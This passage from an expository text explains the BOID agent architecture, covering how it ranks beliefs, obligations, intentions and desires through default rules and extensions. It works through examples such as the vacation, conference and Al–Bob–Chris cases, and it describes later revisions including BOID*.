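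van Zee and colleagues suggest adding a strong belief that Bobby will not rob a bank in any possible future. The two purchases would then be incoherent together. They conclude that Bobby would reject the intention to buy equipment. But P2 requires Bobby to adopt it, since the equipment is affordable on its own, so the intention to buy food has to go instead. Bobby no longer expects to rob a bank, but the remedy turns a prohibition into a prediction, which Bobby would have to revise on learning that it could rob a bank after all. For an agent that should never do such a thing, they recommend removing the action from its repertoire. Neither remedy represents a robbery that Bobby could commit and believes it could commit, but ought not to.

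## How BOID ranks beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

Bobby, the household robot, needs a way to represent that it ought not to rob a bank to pay for its shopping. Cohen and Levesque's logic has operators for belief and choice but none for obligation. Their theory also starts from chosen futures that are already consistent, so it has no procedure for settling conflicts among an agent's motives. For example, someone may have to pay a debt, intend to go to a conference and want a holiday, but have enough money for only one of the three. Until he settles that conflict, he doesn't have the consistent choices that the theory starts from.

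In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed an agent with such a procedure, named for its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. They had in mind an agent overloaded with input, whose main problem is to decide which desires and obligations to follow, given its beliefs and intentions. In BOID, desires are motives from inside the agent, and obligations are motives from outside, for example from a norm or a promise to someone else.

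Broersen and colleagues, following Frank Dignum, argue for representing obligations explicitly because an autonomous agent can violate them, for instance when it has a stronger desire to do something else. Programmers don't usually do this, because they write a program to do what it should do. Obligations can also conflict, in which case the agent has to drop some of them. This approach lets a designer give Bobby an obligation not to rob banks without removing robbery from its repertoire or making it believe that it will never rob one.

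### Default rules and extensions

BOID represents all four attitudes as default rules. A default rule has the form "if a, then w", and an agent may apply it when it accepts a and has accepted nothing that contradicts w. Raymond Reiter introduced such rules for reasoning with incomplete information, and his *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) treats their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more.

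In an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason, he has asked his daughter to turn off the porch light, so he has a reason to believe that it is off. But it was on when he last saw it, so he also has a reason to believe that it is on.

```
asked daughter to turn it off   →   light is off
saw it on earlier               →   light is on
```

Thomason can apply either rule, since he accepts both conditions. Once he applies one, he cannot apply the other, because he has accepted a statement that contradicts its conclusion. He ends up with one of two sets of beliefs, depending on which rule he applied first. Each set is an extension, a set of statements built by applying default rules until no rule adds anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes early systems of this kind as searching for a "fixed point or cognitive equilibrium". If Thomason goes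 outside and sees that the light is on, only one extension remains, because a default rule cannot override an observation.

The general form of a default rule in *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* has a prerequisite, a list of justifications and a consequent. The justifications are the statements that the agent must be able to assume consistently, and they need not include the consequent. Thomason and BOID use only the simplest case, in which the sole justification is the consequent itself.

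In 2000 Thomason proposed treating desires as default rules too. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010), a later version of that work, begins with a limitation of planning programs. They take their goals as given, but people often discard goals while planning. Someone who finds that a long-awaited trip would cost too much, for example, may decide to visit fewer places. Thomason therefore distinguishes wishes from wants. A wish, like the reason for believing that the light is on, carries some weight but may give way to other considerations. A want is a wish that has survived this weighing, and it can serve as a goal.

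BOID takes its rules and extensions from this work and adds obligations and intentions. A rule's meaning depends on the attitude it belongs to. As a belief, "if it rains, the streets are wet" is about what to expect, whereas "if I go to the conference, I spend little" might be an obligation. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) lists these conditional attitudes as one of the main differences between BOID and the Procedural Reasoning System, the program that ran on the robot Flakey. The Procedural Reasoning System stores its attitudes as lists of formulas and starts with a set of goals, while a BOID agent works out its goals from its conditional attitudes.

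### Fifteen kinds of conflict

Broersen and colleagues classify conflicts by the attitudes involved. A conflict can arise within one attitude, which gives four types, or between two, three or all four of them, which gives another six, four and one. The total is fifteen. Four of their examples are:

| Attitudes in conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Desires alone | I want to smoke and I want to be healthy, but smoking endangers my health. |
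| Obligation and intention | I have to see my mother-in-law this weekend, but I already plan to go to a conference. |
| Belief, intention and desire | I intend to go to a conference and want cheap travel, but I know that travel to this conference is expensive. |
| Obligation, intention and desire | I intend to go to a conference and want a luxury hotel, but if I go, I am obliged not to stay in one. |

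The boundaries between these types of conflict are not always clear. The smoker's desires conflict only because he believes that smoking is unhealthy, and the visit conflicts with the conference only because nobody can do both in one weekend. Broersen and colleagues treat those facts as background, but they count the cost of travel as a belief that is part of the conflict. The classification makes little difference to how an agent resolves a conflict, because BOID's procedure doesn't need to identify the type.

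Some beliefs and desires appear to conflict only because they concern different times. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives the example of someone who believes that a fence is white now and wants it to be green later. He can paint the fence. Cohen and Levesque handle this with the operator LATER, but the 2001 version of BOID has no operators for time, so its designer has to write "the fence is white today" and "the fence is green tomorrow" as separate statements. If the designer writes only "white" and "green", and tells the agent that a fence cannot be both, the belief will override the desire and the agent will never want to repaint the fence.

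### From twenty-four orders to six

A BOID agent resolves conflicts between attitudes by ranking the attitudes. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to put four attitudes in order. Broersen and colleagues consider only those in which beliefs come first, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. They call agents with these orders *realistic*. If an agent finds that its car has broken down, its intention to drive somewhere has to give way, however much it wants to go. (Cohen and Levesque's realism is a different condition.)

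Each agent type's name lists the attitudes in the order they overrule one another. A BIOD agent, for example, ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations, and desires. "BOID" is the name of both the architecture and one of its six agent types.

Four labels describe the types:

- **Stable** agents let intentions overrule both desires and obligations.
- **Open-minded** agents let both desires and obligations overrule intentions.
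- **Social** agents let obligations overrule desires.
- **Selfish** agents let desires overrule obligations.

Rao and Georgeff use "open-minded" in a different sense. Broersen and colleagues also call stable agents "simple-minded" and, in one place, "single-minded", another term that Rao and Georgeff use differently.

Dastani and van der Torre begin their paper with a man who has a debt, a planned conference and a desire for a holiday. Each of the six orders leads him to behave differently, once we also consider what he does if his first choice falls through, for example because the conference is cancelled or someone else pays the debt.

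| Order | Type | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | stable, social | conference | debt |
| BIDO | stable, selfish | conference | holiday |
| BOID | social | debt | conference |
| BODI | open-minded, social | debt | holiday |
| BDIO | selfish | holiday | conference |
| BDOI | open-minded, selfish | holiday | debt |

In the story, a friend in the same position decides to go on holiday, finds that the travel agents have sold out, and goes to the conference. The friend's behavior fits the order BDIO. The man himself pays his debt on one occasion and goes to the conference on another, with the same motives both times. None of the six orders fits him, because he does not rank his intentions and obligations against each other. A version of BOID that produces several extensions can represent agents like him.

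The labels are not entirely settled. Broersen and colleagues leave BIDO off their list of selfish types but call a BIDO agent selfish in a worked example. Dastani and van der Torre list it as selfish, as the table does. They also count BOID as stable, because they require only that intentions overrule desires.

Broersen and colleagues think that intentions should normally overrule desires and obligations, because the purpose of intentions is to make behavior stable. Someone who intends to go to the cinema but has an obligation to visit his mother goes to the cinema, unless he reconsiders. Bratman also gives intentions a special status because they make behavior stable, but the rule is crude when applied to every case. Bratman's traveller can reconsider her plans when enough is at stake. A BIOD agent has no measure of what is at stake, so its intention to see a film would also overrule an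 obligation to take someone to hospital.

The same problem arises between obligations and desires. An agent type ranks every rule of one kind above every rule of another, so a social agent has to put its obligation to return a library book above its desire to see a doctor. Dastani and van der Torre acknowledge that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires and other desires above other obligations. They suggest dividing the attitudes into smaller groups, such as serious and minor obligations, and ranking those. The designer would then need a reason for each place in a longer ranking, and the six simple types would no longer cover every agent a designer might want to build.

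### How the agent calculates an extension

A function ρ assigns a different whole number to each rule, and the agent applies rules with lower numbers first. In a BIOD agent, belief rules have the lowest numbers, followed by intention rules, obligation rules and then desire rules. Because no two rules share a number, ρ also settles conflicts between rules of the same type.

The agent starts with a set of observations, W, and builds an extension, E:

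```
A rule a → w is applicable to E if
    a is in E,  w is not in E,  and  ¬w is not in E.
```

E := everything that follows logically from W
repeat
    find all the rules that are applicable to E
    if there are none, stop: E is the extension
    otherwise take the applicable rule with the lowest ρ
    E := everything that follows logically from E and that rule's conclusion
```

Broersen and colleagues' published definition omits the condition that w is not yet in E. Without this condition, a rule remains applicable after the agent has applied it. Read literally, the definition means that the agent would choose the same rule forever, because it still has the lowest number, and never reach the others. Dastani and van der Torre added the condition a year later.

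After each step, the agent searches all its rules for the lowest-numbered one that applies. A realistic agent therefore returns to its beliefs every time it adopts an obligation, intention or desire. Broersen and colleagues draw these returns as feedback loops in their diagrams of the architecture.

The man with the debt shows why the loops are necessary. Logic alone does not prevent someone from going to a conference, going on holiday and paying a debt. What prevents it is his belief that he can afford only one of them, which one can write as three belief rules:

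```
conference   →   no holiday and no debt payment
holiday      →   no conference and no debt payment
debt paid    →   no conference and no holiday
```

At the start he has not accepted any of these conditions, so he cannot apply the rules. A BOID agent in his position first applies its intention to go to the conference. It then returns to its beliefs and concludes that it will neither go on holiday nor pay the debt, which blocks the desire and the obligation. If it had considered its beliefs only at the beginning, it would have adopted all three goals.

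The procedure never produces a contradiction if the observations are consistent, because the agent adds a statement only if its negation does not follow from what it has already accepted. If the number of rules is finite, the procedure always ends, because the agent applies each rule at most once. It gives exactly one result, because there is never a tie for the lowest number.

However, the agent never takes back a statement during a calculation. Once it accepts one, it cannot apply any rule with a contrary conclusion, even a higher-ranked rule whose conditions are met only later.

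### The vacation

Thomason would like to take a long vacation. He would need time off work for that, and he can't get it. Broersen and colleagues turn his example into two beliefs and a desire:

```
belief:   true          →   no time off
belief:   no time off   →   no vacation
desire:   true          →   vacation
```

A condition of "true" means that the rule has no condition, so the agent can apply it from the start. A realistic agent and one that puts desires before beliefs reach different results:

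| Step | Beliefs first | Desires first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts "no time off" | accepts "vacation" |
| 2 | accepts "no vacation" | accepts "no time off" |
| 3 | cannot apply the desire | cannot apply the belief "no time off, so no vacation" |
| Extension | no time off, no vacation | vacation, no time off |

The agent on the right believes that it cannot get time off and still concludes that it will have its vacation. Broersen and colleagues, like Thomason, call this *wishful thinking*. The extension contains no formal contradiction, because the agent never drew the conclusion that would have contradicted its desire.

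Thomason argues for putting beliefs first with the example of a hiker who expects rain and expects to get wet if it rains. He would rather stay dry, but the only reasonable conclusion is that he will get wet. Wishful thinking would also ruin his plans. Suppose he wants to have his umbrella in an hour and believes it is at home. If wanting something were enough to make him expect it, he could plan to stand still for an hour and then have the umbrella.

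To prevent this, Thomason adds a condition to desire rules. An agent cannot apply a desire rule if the belief rules whose conditions it already accepts would together lead to the opposite conclusion. BOID gets the same result in these simple examples from the order in which it applies rules, without a separate test. An agent that applies its beliefs first has already concluded that it will get wet by the time it considers its desire to stay dry.

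### The conference

The most complicated of the fifteen types involves all four attitudes. Someone intends to go to a conference and is obliged not to spend too much on it. He can stay within budget with a cheap flight and a better hotel, or with an expensive flight and a cheap hotel. He wants the better hotel, but he knows the secretary has booked an expensive flight.

```
b1   belief:       true                  →   expensive ticket
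b2   belief:       not too much money    →   better hotel and cheap ticket
b3   belief:       not too much money    →   cheap hotel and expensive ticket
i1   intention:    true                  →   conference
o1   obligation:   conference            →   not too much money
d1   desire:       true                  →   better hotel
```

"Better hotel" is short for "not a cheap hotel", and "cheap ticket" for "not an expensive ticket". BOID's test program does not allow "or" in the conclusion of a rule, so the example uses two rules with the same condition, b2 and b3, to represent a choice between two combinations.

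These rules follow Broersen and colleagues' description in words. In their printed formal rules, the hotels in b2 and b3 are swapped, so b2 combines the cheap hotel with the cheap ticket and b3 combines the better hotel with the expensive ticket. This must be a mistake, because a BIOD agent following the printed rules would end up in the better hotel, but they report that it chooses the cheap one.

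With the corrected rules, the BIOD agent (stable and social) reasons as follows:

1. By b1, it accepts that it has an expensive ticket.
2. By i1, it accepts that it will go to the conference.
3. By o1, it accepts that it will not spend too much money.
4. It returns to its beliefs. It cannot apply b2, because it has already accepted the expensive ticket. By b3, it accepts the cheap hotel.
5. It cannot apply d1, because the better hotel would contradict the cheap one.

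The final extension contains the conference, the expensive ticket, the cheap hotel and not spending too much. This agrees with the published result.

The BIDO agent (stable and selfish) takes the same first two steps and then applies its desire, so it accepts the better hotel. Broersen and colleagues stop there and report an extension with the conference, the expensive ticket and the better hotel. But under their definition the agent must continue, because its obligation, o1, is still applicable. The agent has accepted that it will go to the conference, and nothing in its extension implies that it will spend too much. So it also accepts that it will not spend too much. It then returns to its beliefs, where the expensive ticket blocks b2 and the better hotel blocks b3, and the calculation ends.

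This selfish agent concludes that it will have the expensive flight and the better hotel and stay within its budget, even though neither of the combinations it believes it can afford includes both. A selfish agent should have broken its obligation so that it could get the hotel it wanted.

One more belief rule puts this right:

```
b4   belief:   expensive ticket and better hotel   →   too much money
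```

After accepting the better hotel, the BIDO agent now returns to its beliefs and concludes that it will spend too much, which blocks the obligation. Its extension contains the three statements that Broersen and colleagues report, plus "too much money". The BIOD agent's extension stays the same because it accepts the cheap hotel and never meets the condition of b4.

The agent needs the extra rule because a default rule works in only one direction. In ordinary logic, "if I stay within budget, I have one of these two combinations" implies "if I have neither combination, I am over budget". An agent that has only the first statement as a default rule cannot infer the second.

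Dastani and van der Torre avoid the problem in a similar example about a trip to Washington. A traveller has an obligation to take a cheap room and a desire to stay near the conference. Their agent has belief rules that someone who takes a cheap room will not be close to the conference and that someone who stays close will not have a cheap room. Whichever motive the agent applies first, its beliefs then exclude the other. The social agent takes a cheap room far away, and the selfish agent takes an expensive room nearby.

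### When putting beliefs first is not enough

In the conference example, an obligation led a realistic agent to a conclusion that its beliefs should have ruled out. Desires can have the same effect. Take the earlier conflict among belief, intention and desire, and write it as rules in the obvious way:

```
belief:      conference   →   expensive travel
intention:   true         →   conference
desire:      true         →   cheap travel
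```

The BIOD, BIDO and BOID agents apply the intention before the desire. They accept the conference, conclude that travel will be expensive, and give up on cheap travel. The other three of the six realistic types apply the desire first, which leads to the kind of wishful thinking that the realistic ranking was meant to prevent. A BDIO agent, for example, accepts cheap travel, then the conference, and then cannot apply its belief that travel to the conference is expensive. It expects a cheap trip to a conference that it believes is expensive to reach.

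Ranking beliefs first ensures only that the agent applies a belief before any other rule *when both are applicable*. The belief about travel was not applicable until the agent had accepted the conference, and by then the desire had already blocked it. If the designer again adds the reverse rule, "cheap travel, so no conference", the BDIO agent gives up the conference, as it should if its desires overrule its intentions. The designer could also include "if conference, then expensive travel" among the observations as a statement of ordinary logic, which works in both directions, but then the agent could not treat it as a belief with exceptions.

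Broersen and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2005 paper by defining a property of realistic desires, *a priori realism*, that applies whatever procedure an agent follows. If some of the desires that the agent used to reach an extension are removed and the extension is recalculated, every belief rule that the agent uses the second time must be one that it also used the first time. A desire may therefore lead the agent to new beliefs, but it must not prevent the agent from drawing a conclusion that it would otherwise have drawn.

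The agent that puts desires before beliefs fails this test in the vacation example. Without its desire, it would have applied the rule "no time off, so no vacation". The definition covers only beliefs and desires, but if we treat the BDIO agent's intention as a second desire, its cheap trip fails too. Without its desire for cheap travel, it would have concluded that travel is expensive. The 2005 paper includes an abstract example with the same structure and rules out the corresponding extension.

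Conditional obligations cause similar trouble, since an agent that BOID classifies as social may still break one for the sake of a desire. For example, an agent may intend to go to a conference, want to stay in a luxury hotel, and have an obligation not to stay in one if it goes. A BODI agent ranks obligations above desires and desires above intentions. The obligation does not apply until the agent has accepted the conference, so the agent accepts the luxury hotel first. By the time it accepts the conference, it can no longer apply the obligation. A BIOD agent ranks intentions above obligations and obligations above desires, so it accepts the conference first, then applies the obligation and stays out of the luxury hotel.

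### Wanting decaf does not make it available

A desire can also lead an agent to accept a belief for no good reason. Thomason's example is about coffee:

```
desire:   true         →   have decaf
belief:   have decaf   →   decaf is available
```

The belief that an agent can have decaf only if some is available seems sensible. The agent has no other information about what is available, so nothing blocks its desire for decaf. It accepts that it will have decaf and then concludes that decaf must be available.

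Putting beliefs first does not help, because the agent has no belief that conflicts with the desire. A priori realism doesn't rule this out either. Without the desire, the agent uses no belief rules, so the desire has not prevented it from using any. BOID's calculation reaches the same conclusion about the decaf, as Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) point out in *BOID*, which proposes a revised architecture.

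Thomason thinks that the conclusion is acceptable as a description of the best outcome that the agent's beliefs allow. It is just not something the agent can act on, because it does not include a way of getting the decaf. He therefore extends his logic of beliefs and desires to one that also covers plans, which he calls BDP. In outline, an agent using it does the following:

1. It calculates an extension from its beliefs and desires. This represents the world as it would like it to be, within the limits of what it believes.
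2. It adds a plan, which is a list of actions in order.
3. It sets its desires aside and calculates again, using only its beliefs and the actions in the plan.
4. It keeps the plan only if the second calculation leads to everything in the first extension, including the things it wanted.

Suppose the agent believes that the café has coffee, and that a café with coffee also has decaf. If it plans to order decaf, it can conclude that it will get some from its beliefs and that action alone, so it keeps the plan. Without those beliefs, its only basis for expecting decaf was its desire. It has now set that desire aside, so it cannot conclude that ordering will succeed, and it rejects the plan.

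This test also rules out the cheap trip to the conference. If the agent sets aside its desire for cheap travel and considers only its beliefs and its plan to attend, it will conclude that the travel is expensive, which contradicts its original extension. Thomason's method requires every goal to follow from the agent's beliefs and plans, so it protects against wishful thinking better than a ranking of attitudes does.

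But in Thomason's proposal, the agent has to consider plans while it is still choosing its goals, and there may be very many possible plans. Thomason says the proposal's most obvious weakness is the lack of good ideas about how to implement it. BOID separates the two tasks by first calculating an extension and then passing it to a planning component, which looks for actions that would achieve the agent's goals. This is easier to program, but "decaf is available" may look like a fact to the planner.

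### Telling goals from expectations

The planner receives a single set of statements, which includes both the agent's goals and what it merely expects. Broersen and colleagues say that a desire to go to the dentist may lead to the belief that it will hurt, but not to a desire for pain. The extension, however, contains both "dentist" and "pain", so the planner needs some way to distinguish the goal from its side effect. Cohen and Levesque's account faced the same side-effect problem.

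BOID allows a simpler solution than the modal logics do, because the agent derives each statement by applying a particular rule. It derived "dentist" with a desire rule and "pain" with a belief rule. If the program records which rules it applied, it can pass only the conclusions of desire, obligation and intention rules to the planner as goals. Broersen and colleagues mention that a program may calculate the set of applied rules instead of the whole extension, but they do not propose it for this purpose.

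Their 2005 paper addresses the problem through the design of the components. The belief component includes its input in its output, so the agent believes whatever it observes. The desire, obligation and intention components need not do this. For example, the desire component can take "the dentist will hurt" as input without producing it as a desire.

### The control loop

The calculation of an extension is one part of a loop that the agent repeats for as long as it runs:

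```
set ρ
repeat
    E := calculate_extension(observations, ρ)
    make a plan for E
    update the beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires
forever
```

The designer sets ρ before the loop begins, so the agent's type does not change. On each pass the agent starts again from its current observations, which is how it retracts a goal. Suppose it intended to drive to its mother-in-law's house and then observes that the car has broken down. It builds a new extension in which the intention and any conclusions drawn from it are blocked, so it does not have to search the old extension for everything that depended on the trip.

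Overruling an intention is therefore different from deleting it. Broersen and colleagues describe an agent that intends to go on vacation and then learns that its mother-in-law is in hospital, so it has to visit her. If obligations overrule intentions, the agent makes the visit. It can then return to its old intention and take the vacation, provided that the update has not removed the rule. Broersen and colleagues leave this kind of scheduling for later research.

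They wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog to try out different agent types on their examples. The simpler of its two versions repeatedly finds the applicable rules, selects the one with the lowest ρ and applies it. They note that many existing rule-based systems could do the same job, in which case BOID would mainly help a designer sort rules into groups and order the groups. The prototype supports this modest claim, but short examples do not show how well the six types perform in a changing environment. Kinny and Georgeff's experiments in Tileworld did show this for bold and cautious agents.

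The last step of the loop, the update, is the least developed. Broersen and colleagues name it but do not define it in the single-extension version, and Dastani and van der Torre list it first in their future work. A designer could borrow part of it from Cohen and Levesque. The update could delete a delivery robot's intention to deliver a parcel when the robot believes that it has delivered the parcel or that the reason for delivering it no longer holds. The robot would not need a separate rule for when it believes the delivery is impossible, because that belief already blocks the intention on every pass through the loop.

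## What BOID does when its ranking does not settle a conflict

Broersen and colleagues designed a second version of BOID for agents like the man with the debt, who does not rank his intentions against his obligations. In this version, several rules can share a number. When rules tie for the lowest number, the agent works out separately what follows from applying each of them first. This can produce several extensions, and the agent then has to choose one.

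The ranking can leave a conflict unsettled in two ways. It may not order two of the attitudes. For example, the agent that Broersen and colleagues call "super-selfish" ranks desires directly after beliefs but has no order between intentions and obligations. Two rules of the same attitude may also conflict, as when someone is obliged to be honest and polite, but the honest answer would be rude.

### A visit or a conference

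Someone has an obligation to see his mother-in-law this weekend, but he already intends to go to a conference. He ranks beliefs first and does not rank obligations against intentions.

```
b1   belief:       conference   →   no visit
b2   belief:       visit        →   no conference
i1   intention:    true         →   conference
o1   obligation:   true         →   visit
```

He cannot apply either belief at the start, and i1 and o1 tie, so the calculation branches.

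| Step | If he applies i1 first | If he applies o1 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts the conference | accepts the visit |
| 2 | by b1, accepts "no visit" | by b2, accepts "no conference" |
| 3 | cannot apply o1 | cannot apply i1 |
| Extension | conference, no visit | visit, no conference |

Broersen and colleagues describe this conflict only in words and only in one direction, saying that if he goes to the conference, he cannot see his mother-in-law. Suppose a designer turns that sentence into b1 and leaves out b2. The left-hand branch stays the same. On the right, he accepts the visit, but no rule now leads from the visit to "no conference", so he applies i1 and accepts the conference too. He can't then apply b1, because he has already accepted the visit. In the resulting extension he does both, although he believes that one excludes the other. It looks like the better extension because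 it satisfies both his intention and his obligation.

The designer could instead put "not both" among the observations, much as Pandžić and colleagues do in their later version of BOID. But then the agent could not make an exception if the mother-in-law turned out to be staying at the conference hotel.

The published definition also needs a small correction. It collects every set of statements the agent builds along the way, so even the set the agent starts with would count as an extension. Pandžić and colleagues keep only the sets that are not part of a larger one. There may still be many extensions, because each independent two-way tie doubles their number, and ten such ties give 1,024.

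### Choosing one extension

A further component puts the extensions in order and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner cannot find a feasible plan for it, the component sends the next best. For example, if the component puts the conference first but every flight is full, the planner then receives the extension with the visit. The extension the agent finally selects provides its prior intentions for the next pass through the control loop.

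Broersen and colleagues list six ways to choose:

1. Select an extension at random.
2. Select the beliefs first, and then the desires.
3. Choose the desires that minimise conflicts between beliefs.
4. Select a maximal or a minimal extension.
5. Select the extension with more beliefs, or with more desires.
6. Select the extension that overlaps most with the others.

They admit that all of these have drawbacks, but the agent has to choose something in order to act. They do not name the drawbacks, but the weekend example shows several. Counting beliefs or desires does not help, because each extension contains one goal and one belief about what will not happen. Looking for a maximal extension does not help either, if that means one that is not part of another, because no finished extension is part of another. Counting all the statements would make the choice depend on wording, since a designer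 can split "conference" into "travel to the conference" and "give a talk".

The sixth method favours options that come in several versions. If he can reach the conference by train or by car, he has two conference extensions, which overlap with each other more than either does with the visit. The method then selects the conference because there are two ways to get there.

The prototype that approximates this version of BOID settles a clash between two rules of the same attitude by trying them in the order they appear in its file, so the extension it finds first depends on that order. It can then go back and try the alternatives.

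An agent can settle some ties between beliefs by making an observation. Broersen and colleagues also suggest attaching gains and losses to the rules, which would bring BOID closer to decision theory, but they leave this for later research.

Returning the selected extension to the agent as intentions can make a choice unstable. Suppose the man chooses at random, and his new intentions replace his old ones. If he chooses the visit, the tie disappears because his intention now agrees with his obligation. If he chooses the conference, the obligation remains and the tie returns on the next pass. The chance that he still intends to go to the conference after five passes is 1 in 32, even if nothing else changes. To make his choice last, the designer would have to rank his intentions above his obligations once he has chosen.

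The designer must also decide which statements in the extension become intentions. If all of them do, someone who chooses to go to the dentist and expects pain will intend the pain on the next pass.

### Al, Bob and Chris

Settling each conflict as soon as it arises can go wrong, although it would avoid building so many extensions. *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) gives an example. Al gathers information for other agents in an organisation. He is obliged to do one task for Bob, his boss, and another for Chris, a co-worker, but he cannot do both. If Al does not intend to meet an obligation to someone, a norm also requires him to tell that person.

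Dignum and colleagues distinguish norms from obligations by the consequences of ignoring them. Breaking an obligation brings a definite punishment, such as losing an hour's pay for repeatedly arriving late. Ignoring a norm has no direct penalty, but an employee who always comes in an hour after everyone else may slowly lose standing.

The norm about telling Bob does not apply until Al decides against Bob's task. Suppose the task is trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable, and Al cannot reach Bob today. Using invented numbers, let the harm be 2 if Al doesn't do Bob's task, 3 if he doesn't do Chris's, and another 10 if he drops Bob's task without telling him. If Al compares only the two tasks, he drops Bob's. On the next pass he finds that he should tell Bob and can't, so the total harm is 12. If he had looked ahead, he would have done Bob's task and told Chris, and the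 harm would have been 3.

Dignum and colleagues therefore change the agent's interpreter so that, before Al decides, it adds the events that his possible decisions would trigger. Without the norm, Al has three options: do Bob's task, Chris's task, or neither. With the norm, he has eight. If he does either task, he can tell or not tell the person he lets down, which gives four options. If he does neither, he can tell both, only Bob, only Chris, or nobody, which gives four more.

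Normally, a socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris, because he ranks obligations to his boss above those to a co-worker. But suppose Chris is under severe personal stress and another norm protects colleagues in that position. If nothing determines how this norm ranks against Al's other duties, Al may reasonably help either Bob or Chris, depending on his own preferences.

In BOID, one can write the case like this:

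```
obligation:   true                →   task for Bob
obligation:   true                →   task for Chris
obligation:   no task for Bob     →   tell Bob
obligation:   no task for Chris   →   tell Chris
belief:       task for Bob        →   no task for Chris
belief:       task for Chris      →   no task for Bob
belief:       true                →   cannot tell Bob
```

If "cannot tell Bob" excludes "tell Bob", Al does Bob's task and tells Chris in one extension, and does Chris's task without telling Bob in the other. Al can compare the two before committing to either. Broersen and colleagues use the example to argue for completing every extension before selecting one, since an agent that looks only at the two clashing obligations will miss the norm. The argument also counts against their simpler version of BOID, in which the agent accepts the lowest-numbered obligation before working out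 the consequences.

Once the extensions are complete, the agent must still choose well among them. None of the six methods counts broken obligations or weighs how serious they are, so Al could still select the extension in which Bob hears nothing. The translation also loses the original norm's dependence on what Al *intends*, because BOID's rules can only mention what he does. In their 2005 paper, Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that such rules cannot place one attitude inside another, and suggest a richer language that would allow it.

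In *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, Broersen (2020) raises a related problem based on a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm. Suppose an agent ought to help someone. If it helps, it ought to tell them it will, and if it doesn't help, it ought not to tell them it will. The agent intends not to help. If the agent does not rank intentions against obligations, Broersen lists two extensions, "don't help but tell" and "don't help and don't tell", and says BOID is wrong to allow the first.

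But BOID does not allow it. The obligation to tell applies only once the agent has accepted that it will help, so the rules lead to either "help and tell" or "don't help and don't tell". Both are coherent, and one would expect both from an agent that has not ranked its intention against its obligation. Broersen accepts only the second, which is also what BOID gives if the agent ranks intentions above obligations.

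### Trivial obligations and serious desires

The objection that a social agent has to return its library book before it sees a doctor applies to Broersen and colleagues' definition of an agent type, not to the agent's calculation, which works with any order of rules. A designer could therefore rank the obligation to take someone to hospital first, the desire to see a doctor second and the obligation to return the book third.

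This gives the designer far more freedom. Three obligations and three desires can be ordered in 720 ways. Only 72 of those put all the obligations above all the desires or all the desires above all the obligations, so most of the resulting agents are neither social nor selfish.

Ranking individual rules still does not let an agent add up its reasons. Suppose someone would rather spend the day at the beach than keep any one of three small promises. If his desire for the beach ranks above each promise, it also defeats all three together, even if he would rather keep all three than go to the beach. He needs weights to compare the beach with the combined promises, such as the gains and losses that Broersen and colleagues mention.

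Other bad results look like the fault of the ranking but have a different cause. Broersen adapts this example from J. Hansen:

```
intention:    true    →   party
obligation:   party   →   drink with friends
desire:       party   →   drive
intention:    drive   →   don't drink
```

The agent ranks intentions first, then obligations, then desires. It accepts going to the party, then drinking, then driving. It cannot apply its intention not to drink if it drives, because it has already accepted drinking. It drives home drunk, although the intention that should have prevented this ranks above the obligation and the desire.

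The designer could move the desire to drive ahead of the obligation to drink. The agent would then drive and stay sober, but only because its desire to drive now outranks its obligation to drink with its friends. A better solution is to add the reverse intention, "if I drink, I don't drive". The agent then drinks and doesn't drive, and the designer doesn't have to change the ranking.

### Programming the deliberation itself

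Reordering the rules does not change the order in which the agent performs its tasks. A BOID agent selects an extension before it looks for a plan. Broersen asks why the agent should spend time resolving a conflict over something it cannot bring about.

In *Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans*, Dastani and van der Torre (2004) had let the programmer choose this order. Their language has separate steps for observing, generating sets of goals, selecting goals, making plans and carrying them out, which the programmer can combine in various ways. Al's programmer could, for instance, have him look for plans for both tasks before he selects one.

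Plans can also conflict when their goals are compatible. For example, two errands may both need the same car at noon. In the 2004 language, the agent can detect such conflicts from a description of its resources, or the programmer can write a procedure for handling them. The programmer can also use the language to express a better selection method than the six Broersen and colleagues list, but still has to find one.

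The 2005 paper by Broersen and colleagues divides the work differently, treating each attitude as a component with inputs and outputs and separating conflicts within a component from conflicts between components. The obligation component can resolve a conflict between honesty and politeness internally and pass only the result to the rest of the agent. A designer can then change how it resolves such conflicts without changing how the agent resolves conflicts between obligations and desires. In Al's case, however, he would again decide too early if his obligation component chose between Bob and Chris before his belief component had derived that he couldn't reach Bob.

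Under the 2005 paper's test of realism, a desire must not stop an agent from drawing a conclusion it would otherwise have drawn. The test can be applied to the weekend example if the obligation and the intention are treated as desires. With b2 missing, the agent had one extension with only the conference and another with both the conference and the visit. The second fails the test, because without the obligation the agent would have concluded that there would be no visit. The calculation never produced an extension with only the visit, so the agent is left with the conference and, because b2 is missing, has settled a conflict it was supposed to leave open.

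### Reasoning backwards from a purpose

Pandžić and colleagues (2022) changed the rules themselves. An agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way it comes across a drowning child. In the original BOID, two default rules represent its obligations:

```
promise          →   meet friend
child drowning   →   help
```

Ranking the second rule first gives the right answer, but the agent does not represent why helping is more important. The new architecture, BOID*, adds rules that lead from a purpose to what the agent must do to achieve it. Pandžić and colleagues call these abductive rules, after abduction, which is reasoning from a result back to something that would explain it.

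```
in order to keep promises   →   meet friend
in order to save a life     →   help
```

Keeping promises and saving lives are the values from which the agent starts. It decides what to do in stages:

1. *Generating goals.* The agent applies only its beliefs and its prior intentions. It already intends to meet the friend because of the promise, so that is its goal for now.
2. *Building chains.* Starting from each value, it works back to an action and then to the conditions for that action. One chain goes from saving a life to helping to the drowning child, and the other from keeping promises to the lunch to the promise.
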